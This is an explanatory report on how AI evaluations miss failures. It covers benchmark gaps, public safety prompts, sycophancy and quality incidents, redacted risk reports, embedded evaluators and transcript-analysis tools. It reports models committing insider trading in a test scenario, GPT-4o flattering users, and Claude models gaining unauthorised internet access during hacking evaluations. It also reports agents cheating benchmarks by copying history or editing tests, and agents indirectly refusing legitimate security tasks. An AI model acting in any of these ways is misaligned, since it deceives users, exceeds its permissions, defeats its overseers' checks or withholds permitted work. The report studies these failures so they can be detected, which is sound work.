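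| Regulations | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Asking for more information | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Benchmark B has much larger totals, but the second step gives both benchmarks equal weight. The method classes a concept as missing if its coverage is almost exactly zero, and as under-represented if its coverage is in the lowest tenth of the remaining concepts.

Bohacek and colleagues applied this to ten common benchmarks using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. A few concepts dominated, and one of the best covered was discussion of English Premier League football, especially the Manchester teams. Together, the benchmarks missed 314 concepts, about 1% of the total. These included explaining why the assistant needs more information, explaining its limitations, and regulatory compliance. Explaining the need for more information is closely related to a common fault in ordinary conversations,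 where models go ahead without asking a necessary question.

The method also found gaps within single benchmarks. On SWE-bench, compilers and computer security were among the least covered topics. The list of twelve software projects behind that benchmark supports this result independently of the autoencoder, since none of them is a compiler or a security tool.

Nine of the ten benchmarks missed at least 30% of all concepts, but not every concept is relevant to every benchmark. A test of pronouns, for example, doesn't need to cover football. Of the concepts that a model judged relevant to each benchmark, the share missed ranged from 4.9% to 34.5%.

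Some concepts may also appear to be missing because of how coverage is calculated. The main analysis uses the text of the test items, which rarely contains anything an assistant would say. A concept such as "explaining its limitations" could therefore score zero even if the questions regularly led models to do so. Bohacek and colleagues did include models' answers when they analysed Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which people chose the better of two answers. Rejecting inappropriate requests was still one of the least covered concepts, so leaving out the answers can't fully explain the gaps.

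The method's most basic limit is that it finds only concepts the model already represents. If a model doesn't represent some legal duty at all, no feature will correspond to it, and the duty won't appear on the list of gaps. Repeating the analysis with concepts from a different model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, gave similar broad themes, though the individual concepts did not match one to one.

### Tests built from known weaknesses

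Another way to fill gaps is to ask people for failures that the usual tests miss, as Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) did for *Blind-Spots-Bench*. In October 2025, each student in a graduate AI course at EPFL, a Swiss university, proposed five questions that seemed easy for people but that leading models got wrong. The researchers received about 287 questions and kept 235 after removing duplicates, questions that models easily solved, and questions too hard for people. Typical tasks are to write a string of an exact length or to draw a dog with five legs.

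The researchers then tested 38 models. Each model answered every written-answer question four times, and Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers against a detailed solution. It agreed with human graders on 96.6% of the written answers and 90.9% of the images. On the text-only questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 83%, while the best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 74%. Gaps of about this size also appeared between closed and open models with similar scores on an index of ten established text benchmarks. Santelmo and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned the open models for well-known tests.

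The gap of ten percentage points amounts to only about 11 of the roughly 108 text-only questions, and the two scores have standard errors of 3.2 and 3.6 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction is more convincing, because the students picked questions to defeat two leading models of the time. Those were probably closed models, and if so, the selection should have lowered the scores of related models and narrowed the gap.

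The questions were also easier for models than their origin suggests. GPT-5 was already available when the students wrote them, yet in the later test it answered 71% of the text-only questions correctly. Some students may have seen a model on a bad attempt or used a weaker setting. A single failure can be a poor guide to what a model usually does. No one has measured how well people do on these questions, so "easy for people" is still the researchers' judgement.

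A test built from known weaknesses can therefore reveal something new about a model, such as a gap that older benchmarks had hidden, but it is much less likely to reveal a new kind of failure. Spatial reasoning was the most common skill in the set, with 53 occurrences, and counting was also frequent. Researchers had already documented weaknesses in both. Santelmo and colleagues take this agreement as support for their categories, but it also suggests that students asked for failures mostly rediscovered well-known ones. Every question also needed an objectively correct answer, which rules out faults such as flattery or slightly overconfident advice.

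### When the test is public

Published tests can also appear in a model's training data. Henselmans and Libert (2026), in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, found something closer to the reverse of the usual worry, which is that a model will learn to behave well on the published test alone. They used a 2023 scenario in which a model under pressure to make money for its firm can trade illegally on inside information. They wrote 200 versions with the same meaning, 50 in each of four length groups from much shorter to much longer, and ran every version 100 times on each model.

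Llama 3.3 took part in insider trading in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt, but in only 1% of runs with much shorter versions. For Qwen 3, the rates were about 31% and 0%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused in every run. An evaluator who used only the published prompt would have judged Llama 3.3 much more prone to insider trading than one who used only the short versions, and neither would have known how much the result depended on the prompt.

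Henselmans and Libert suspect that exposure to the published prompt created a narrow weakness around it, though they leave the cause open. The evidence for exposure is weak. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, a longer account from Aithos, the foundation behind the study, acknowledges that Claude Haiku 3 also did worst near the published prompt, although its training data should predate publication. The original researchers designed the scenario to put a model under pressure, and a much shorter version may apply less pressure. Qwen 3 also did about as badly on rewordings of similar length as on the original, which would be surprising if it had memorised the exact words. A better test would compare the published scenario with unpublished ones that are equally long and apply the same pressure.

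Henselmans has since described the pattern that evaluators usually fear. In a later study with another published scenario, models almost always objected to an instruction to dismiss animal welfare, but no longer did so consistently when the researchers paraphrased the scenario. The comment gives no figures. This pattern is more dangerous than the insider-trading result because models would pass the published test but still fail on paraphrased versions.

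Both results support Henselmans and Libert's recommendation to use many rewordings and keep some of them private. But outsiders can't check private tests for mistakes, and faulty tasks are common even in benchmarks that anyone can inspect.

### Longer conversations and other languages

The six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues mapped test models with one question at a time, almost always in English. A test that ends after the first reply can't catch the many failures that take more than one message to appear, such as contradicting an earlier answer, drifting away from the user's goal or returning the same bad draft after each correction. Prandi and colleagues point out that these benchmarks also don't test for hallucination in extended dialogues.

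Even a failure that can happen in a single reply becomes more likely over a long conversation. If a model had an independent 2% chance of a serious error in each reply (an invented figure), the chance of at least one in 20 replies would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Real replies are not independent, because a model builds on what it has already said, so an evaluator can't calculate the true figure from single replies.

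In τ-Bench, some simulated customers press an airline's agent for improper refunds. Longer tests like this can measure how a model responds to a customer who keeps asking, whereas a test with a single request would measure only whether the model knew the policy.

Tests in English leave similar gaps. BBQ, which supplies nearly all the bias questions in Prandi and colleagues' count, covers nine protected characteristics from a mainly Western point of view. Such a test could easily miss stereotypes about a caste or a regional accent, even in a perfect translation. Bohacek and colleagues also found that LogicBench, a test of logical reasoning, missed a concept for mathematics and logic in several languages. An English test also could not have shown that Basque was the exception in the 13-language comparison of how similar models' creative answers are.

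A model may do worse on an English question because it contains a foreign name. Bohacek and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored poorly on items that activated a concept labelled "Foreign languages, names". To check this, they wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right in eight of the runs without names and three of the runs with them.

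This is a good example of a coverage study leading to a specific test, but the test is weak. With ten runs on each side, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The test also compares foreign names with no names, so any pair of names might have had the same effect. Running the problem again with names such as "Peter" and "John" would help show whether it matters that the names are foreign.

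### Are the gaps justified?

No test suite can cover everything. Henselmans and Libert needed 20,000 runs per model to test the rewordings of one scenario. Doing the same for one scenario in each of the 22 categories in the EU code, in 13 languages, would take 5.7 million runs per model and still leave out most situations. Bohacek and colleagues don't expect any single benchmark to cover every concept.

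Evaluators can also defend some gaps as deliberate. If they can't test for everything, it makes sense to start with failures that could kill many people, even if this leaves less time for bias or bad advice. But that priority doesn't explain the pattern in public benchmarks, where Prandi and colleagues found 17 questions about weapons of mass destruction and more than 100,000 about hallucination. Developers' confidential tests may follow the priority more closely, though outsiders can't easily tell.

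Interviews suggest that developers consider more than severity when choosing what to test. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) includes interviews with ten people who work for model developers. One said that companies evaluate social effects only if the evaluations "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the political climate was a reason to play it down. Others said that companies focus more on toxic content because it threatens their reputation.

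Reuel and colleagues also scored 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outside researchers. Scores on seven topics, including bias, privacy and unequal performance for different groups, ran from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for these topics but gave a developer's report 0 on any topic it left out. Developers may also have run tests that they did not publish.

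Outside researchers can fill some of the gaps, but they mostly study popular models from the United States and China. Their results also tend to arrive after people have started using the model. A less popular model may not have been evaluated for bias by either its developer or outside researchers.

Evaluators who give priority to severe harms also overlook how much small harms add up. Suppose a fault wastes five minutes in one of every 100 conversations, and a service handles 100 million conversations a day (these figures are invented). Users would lose about 83,000 hours every day, though no single case would seem worth a test.

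If a category has no tests, evaluators also have no results to help them judge whether it deserves more attention. A few tests would be enough to start with. If a failure occurs in 10% of relevant situations, testing 30 independently chosen situations gives about a 96% chance of seeing it at least once.

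## Why do failures that someone noticed stay out of the record, and what changes that?

In April 2025, OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery, but some staff noticed something odd about a new version of GPT-4o before its release. The company launched it anyway and began withdrawing it four days later. In two later episodes at Anthropic, users complained for weeks before the company identified what was wrong. All three episodes are unusually well documented because the companies published their own explanations. Those explanations may favor the companies, and they cover only faults that the companies eventually confirmed.

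### Testers who thought something was off

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that each update to GPT-4o went through. Automated evaluations covered skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as chat and personality. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the new model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions by measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage.

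OpenAI's April update did well in automated evaluations, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried about tone and style, and the testing did not explicitly identify the problem as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI chose to rely on the good numbers over a few testers' impressions.

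The rollout began on April 24. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the model's sycophancy because it used the same kind of user rating as the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A model that has learned to earn more approval will tend to do well in a test of approval, even if it earns that approval by being sycophantic.

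People at OpenAI already had most of what they needed to identify the problem. The company's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of that research had become part of the launch process, so a tester who disliked the model's tone had no score to point to. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, sjadler (2025), a former head of OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, writes that the company hadn't run the right tests. He also asks what such tests would have shown, which is a harder question because the company would still have had to weigh a poor result against a good A/B test.

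OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also promised to treat personality, reliability, hallucination and deception problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good, and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance, so users who noticed a change had little to attribute it to.

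### Three bugs that looked like noise

The second episode began in early August 2025, when users started reporting worse answers from Claude. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent, and found three separate faults in the systems that run its models.

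The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version that accepted much longer texts. Starting August 5, it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic then increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first one, so one user could get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing.

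A configuration error on August 25 caused the second fault, which occasionally made models produce very unlikely tokens. Someone who wrote in English might get an answer with a Thai word in the middle, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third arose when engineers removed a workaround from December 2024, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable next tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on details such as how many requests a server was processing together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

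Most people would recognise a stray Thai word as a fault. But Anthropic received reports of different symptoms, at different rates, from users of different models and platforms, and these did not suggest a single cause. Staff did not immediately connect the jump in complaints on August 29 with the traffic change made that day.

The company's evaluations did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that makes a syntax error may fix it two steps later and still pass the task. A fault that affects few requests also barely changes the average. If misrouting lowered the chance of completing a task by 20 percentage points (an invented figure), the average success rate would fall by 0.16 points with 0.8% of requests affected, and by only 3.2 points in the worst hour, when 16% were affected. An evaluation that did not go through the public servers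 would not have encountered the misrouting.

Reading the bad conversations would have helped, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers can look at them, especially if the user has not submitted them as feedback. As a result, a company may hold the transcript of a failure that nobody is allowed to open. Relaxing such rules would have a real downside, though, because people tell chatbots things they would not want an engineer to read.

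Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and added a check for unexpected characters. It promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public and to develop better tools for following up on complaints without compromising privacy.

### A lower score that the first tests missed

About six months later, the company had a similar problem with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints of March and April 2026 to three product changes. The new continuous checks might not have helped, because these changes did not affect the interface other developers use to access the models.

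On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from high to medium. At the high setting, it sometimes thought for so long that it seemed to have frozen. Before the change, internal tests had shown that medium made it slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and the company judged that loss acceptable. Users disagreed, and after a month Anthropic reversed the change.

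The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete its old reasoning once, to save time. Instead, it kept deleting its reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so it had less and less record of why it made its earlier choices. It seemed forgetful and repetitive to users. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and the staff's own use of the product.

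Staff had trouble reproducing the bug because two unrelated experiments interfered. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed its reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested public builds. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

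A drop of this size is easy to miss. Suppose that an agent's true success rate falls from 70% to 67% (again invented). At rates this high, the sample-size formula from the goblin example becomes

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which gives about 3,800 tasks per version for the same 80% chance of detection. With 500 tasks per version, the chance would be only about 17%. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the noise, and so does repeating each task, but a team that sees "no significant change" on a few hundred tasks has learned little about a loss of three points.

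The 3% drop could itself be due to chance. Anthropic found it in one evaluation out of a broader set and did not publish its margin of error, and if you run enough evaluations, one of them will show a drop by chance. Chance is less likely here because the drop appeared in two models. Removing the instruction also does little harm if it turns out not to have caused the drop.

Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the standing instructions, and to release more gradually any change that might make the product less capable. It reported a test of one of these remedies, in which Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the faulty code from March 26 and the other code needed to understand it, while Opus 4.6 did not.

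### Why the warnings lost

The faults lasted very different lengths of time.

| Fault | Introduced | First fixed or withdrawn | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | April 24, 2025 | April 28 | 4 |
| Misrouted requests | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Unlikely tokens in answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Wrong results from the fast method | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 to 12, depending on the model | 9 to 18 |
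| Lower default reasoning | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Limits on answer length | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

A fault's severity does not explain these differences very well. GPT-4o's flattery reached ChatGPT's users within about a day, and they could all describe much the same problem. Anthropic caught the length limits quickly because it was already investigating. The misrouting lasted a month but affected few people for most of that time, and their reports were mixed in with everyone else's.

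OpenAI gave its testers' warning less weight than the numbers partly because of the form the warning took. People at a launch meeting can compare a score with the previous version's score, but they have no agreed level at which "slightly off" should stop a launch. If one of the testers had used the word "sycophancy", they would at least have had a published rule to apply and a reason to ask for a test. This is speculation, but it fits what happened after the launch, when the fault had a name and the company made it part of the process within days.

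Anthropic's users faced a different obstacle. The company did not know which of its decisions their complaints were about, so nobody weighed the complaints against a launch decision. In 2026 it said that people who had sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples online had made the fixes possible. An engineer can rerun a prompt when the message includes it with the answer and the time, whereas a message that Claude "got worse this week" only adds to the number of complaints.

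### When complaints are wrong

Companies have good reasons not to act on every complaint of decline. People are more likely to remember answers that annoyed them, and they give a model harder tasks as they come to trust it, so a model that hasn't changed can still seem to get worse. Suppose 2% of users complain in an ordinary week, and a fault doubles that rate among the 1% of users it affects. The overall rate rises from 2% to 2.02%, which no company could distinguish from an ordinary week. Users can also notice a real change but misidentify its cause. In 2025, Anthropic stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, so by its account, users who blamed a real decline on either were mistaken.

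Acting on feedback can also create new failures. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning because users had complained about delays, which led to the complaints about its intelligence. OpenAI's new reward was also an attempt to learn from users' ratings.

Testers' impressions raise a similar problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one update in 20 has a serious fault and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. They would feel uneasy about 22% of all updates, and only about 14% of those would be faulty. A company that held back every update that worried its testers would delay about six sound updates for each faulty one. With these numbers, launching an update that worries testers makes sense if a bad launch does less than about seven times as much harm as a delay.

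A good A/B test result should reassure the company only if a fault would have made that result less likely. If 80% of updates without a fault and 20% of faulty ones do well in the test, a good result lowers the chance of a fault from 14% to about 4%. If updates that make the model flatter users do as well as updates without a fault, the chance stays at 14%. OpenAI's mistake was arguably to treat its A/B test as the first case when it was closer to the second.

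A company can respond to testers' warnings without cancelling a launch by taking a few days to find out what the testers mean. The testers could save the answers that bothered them, and someone could count how often the old and new versions produce similar ones. Sometimes it is also easy to act without proof. Anthropic never reproduced the third 2025 bug on Sonnet 4, but it reversed the change for that model anyway.

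### What stays inside the company

Sometimes a company confirms and records a failure but leaves it out of the public report. Outsiders usually can't tell when this has happened. METR has seen both the public and private versions of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the private version of the August 2026 report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, but they did not think the report came close to confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right,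 someone who reasoned correctly from the public report would still have rated the monitoring too highly. Greenblatt, as a user, also saw worse behaviour than Anthropic's system cards had led him to expect.

The public version can also sound more certain than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the two versions of the August report said about how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. The public version said "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was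 to 2.

That line also mattered to the conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company withholds some safety information because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, because it is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders can rarely check whether they apply to a particular deletion.

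Publication also does not guarantee that anyone notices. The August report disclosed that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic had not run the filters meant to block help with biological weapons on a large set of conversations with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious item in the report, but most press coverage led with the company's new rating of misalignment risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other mishaps from the same report, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Companies have an incentive to disclose less, because publishing such failures draws critical articles that they could usually avoid by keeping quiet.

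### What outside access has found

The clearest evidence that outside scrutiny brings out unrecorded failures is an incident that Anthropic's staff found while collecting material to share with METR. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered the set in August, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

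Anthropic then searched much more widely. It scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity. The missing incident had been in the company's own records for about seven months, and it was found because somebody had to assemble those records for an outsider. This is one case, and Anthropic might have found the incident later anyway.

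Reports have also changed during METR's reviews. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, from February 11 and March 3, and expected the company to update the public version to match the second. In May, METR (2026) expected similar changes to the public version of another report.

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to its own employees'. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish. The article also quotes Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

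Deeper access seems to make redaction more of a problem. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their October review before the new arrangement, and Anthropic removed nothing from it, though it could have vetoed the whole review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more of the company's data, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore get a judgement they could not have formed themselves and a warning that they can't check much of it.

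### Evaluators with narrower access

OpenAI followed in November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the projects directly concern unrecorded failures. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

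Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators need to work inside AI companies because outside testing has usually covered only the finished model, shortly before release. Its main example is an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems earlier in 2026. The attack happened much earlier in development, so a test of the final model could not have caught it.

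Critics say OpenAI's programme offers much less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

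The rules on what evaluators can publish from conversations with employees matter a good deal for failures that someone noticed but did not record. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

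Under these terms, an evaluator who heard from a tester in April 2025 that GPT-4o felt slightly off could not have published the remark unless OpenAI confirmed it or the evaluator turned it into a test. A test might well have been better than the remark, provided that the subject was within the evaluator's agreed scope and the evaluator could talk to the tester.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. The team of six has four months to do the work. These pilots are too recent to have shown any effect.

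### Vetoes, transcripts and registers

There is less evidence that OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative grounds works, because outsiders normally can't count the launches that testers stop. OpenAI did pause internal use of a long-running model after staff saw it misbehave, so employees' observations can halt a deployment. But the staff had seen specific incidents, which are much easier to act on than a feeling. The promise also didn't stop goblin metaphors from later spreading through ChatGPT's answers, since nobody is likely to block a launch over one harmless metaphor.

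Publishing transcripts has worked better. Kirgis and colleagues based their account of what scores leave out partly on closely reading hundreds of public agent transcripts. They note that the leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench now release transcripts with their scores. They also cite a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for agents, that had led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

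Public transcripts let other people examine the same evidence with questions the original evaluators may never ask. Publishing transcripts suits benchmarks much better than real conversations, because of privacy. Even benchmark transcripts can reveal answers that later models will find online. Publishing them after a delay, or giving them only to researchers who agree not to redistribute them, would reduce that risk.

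A public register of benchmark faults would address the narrower problem of duplicated work. The two overlapping reviews of τ-Bench Airline are good evidence that a register is needed, but not that people would use one. Someone would have to settle disputed entries and persuade evaluators to check it before they quote a score.

### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A clear advantage of a legal duty over voluntary reporting is that a company can't avoid bad publicity by keeping quiet.

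The thresholds are high, however. California's list covers deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The last item is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

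None of the seven faults in the table above would have come close to qualifying as a reportable incident under SB 53. Even a model's unauthorised access to another company's systems is not by itself on the law's list of reportable incidents, so SB 53 may not have required Anthropic to report its four incidents.

Lowering the threshold to include ordinary failures would not work either if each failure needed its own report. A service with 100 million conversations a day and a reportable failure in one of every 10,000 (both figures invented) would send the state 10,000 reports a day, and officials would face the same problem as the engineers who read user complaints. Regular totals by type of failure, with an explanation of how the company counted them, would be much easier to use. A company that counted badly would still report low totals, so outsiders would also need to check its counts against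 a sample of transcripts.

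## Which methods find failures that nobody thought to ask about?

Outsiders who check a company's totals against a sample of transcripts still need to know what to look for. Some methods need less guidance than others. A person can read transcripts with no question in mind. A program can compare groups of transcripts, or many models' answers to one test, and pick out whatever is unusual. A language model can search thousands of transcripts for a behaviour, but someone usually has to describe it first. An auditing agent, which invents new situations for a model, also needs instructions about what kind to invent.

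### Reading without a question

In open reading, the reader notes anything that looks wrong or strange in a sample of transcripts. The reader then groups similar notes, names each group, and defines it with examples of what counts and what doesn't. Other people, or a judge model, can use these definitions as a rubric for the remaining transcripts.

A random sample of runs gives the most representative picture but can easily miss rare problems. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* therefore suggests adding runs that are measurably unusual, such as successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that nearly hit a limit, and runs where an agent failed a task easier than one it had solved. To cover more transcripts, a reader can read some in full and only the beginning and end of others.

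The guide's worked example shows how notes become a rubric. Agents had scored unexpectedly low on security puzzles, so the researchers read some of the worst runs. In several, the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. Searching for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found only a few cases, because the models refused in many ways. The researchers then defined four categories: an earnest attempt, a partial refusal that still led to real progress, an indirect refusal in which the agent avoided the task without saying so, and a persistent refusal to try.

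Reading transcripts of runs is slow. Runs averaged about 115,000 tokens in the tests by Kapoor and colleagues. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a run of that length takes nearly six hours to read, and 50 would take a full-time reader about seven weeks. People who read without a hypothesis also miss things. Just over a third of the students who had no hypothesis failed to see the gorilla in Yanai and Lercher's data.

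### Comparing groups of transcripts

Most of what agents do is routine, so a reader could save a lot of time by skipping the steps that every agent takes. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a tool for doing this. They observed that misbehaviour is often more common in some groups of runs than in others. The searcher therefore supplies only the groups, such as several models on one benchmark or one model on several benchmarks. Hodoscope then works in five steps:

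1. **Summarise.** Hodoscope treats each tool call as one action. GPT-5.2 reduces it to two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, and leaves out names that belong to a particular project. A command that prints lines 360 to 380 of a file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file", for the purpose of "inspecting surrounding logic".
2. **Embed.** Another model turns each summary into an embedding, here a list of 3,072 numbers, so that similar actions from different projects end up close together.
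3. **Map.** A technique named t-SNE flattens these lists into a two-dimensional map that tries to keep neighbours together. Hodoscope temporarily duplicates actions from the smaller groups so that the largest group doesn't dominate the layout.
4. **Compare.** Hodoscope estimates how densely each group's actions cover every part of the map, then subtracts the average density of the other groups.
5. **Review.** A person looks at the areas where one group is unusually dense, which appear in red, clicks on points to read the original actions, and decides whether anything is wrong.

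With K groups, and f_g(p) for the density of group g at point p, the difference in step 4 is:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (sum of the other groups' densities at p) / (K − 1)

Suppose three models have densities of 6, 1 and 0 in one part of the map. The difference for the first model is 6 − (1 + 0)/2 = 5.5, so that area is red on its map.

Hodoscope can also rank the actions for a reviewer who prefers a list. It starts with an action from the most distinctive area. It then repeatedly picks the action with the highest score, which is the distance on the map to the nearest action already picked, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with Δ. Including distance in the score keeps the list from filling up with near-copies of its first item.

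The main discovery was a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which most of the code is removed from real software projects and agents have to rewrite it. When Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models, MiniMax-M2.5 stood out for a cluster of commands that read a project's history. The benchmark's designers had left the old history in place, so an agent could look up the original code and copy it. After the maintainers removed the history and re-evaluated the models, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds.

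Four other models each lost about 12.5 percentage points. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests the benchmark has 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, and the other four lost two each. Losing two tasks could easily be chance for any single model. MiniMax-M2.5's drop is harder to attribute to chance, especially given the longer running time.

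Hodoscope also found two problems that researchers already knew about. IQuest-Coder-V1 repeatedly looked up fixes on SWE-bench, and GPT-5 cheated on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. Hodoscope's map separated several cheating strategies on ImpossibleBench, including editing the tests and adding special cases to satisfy them.

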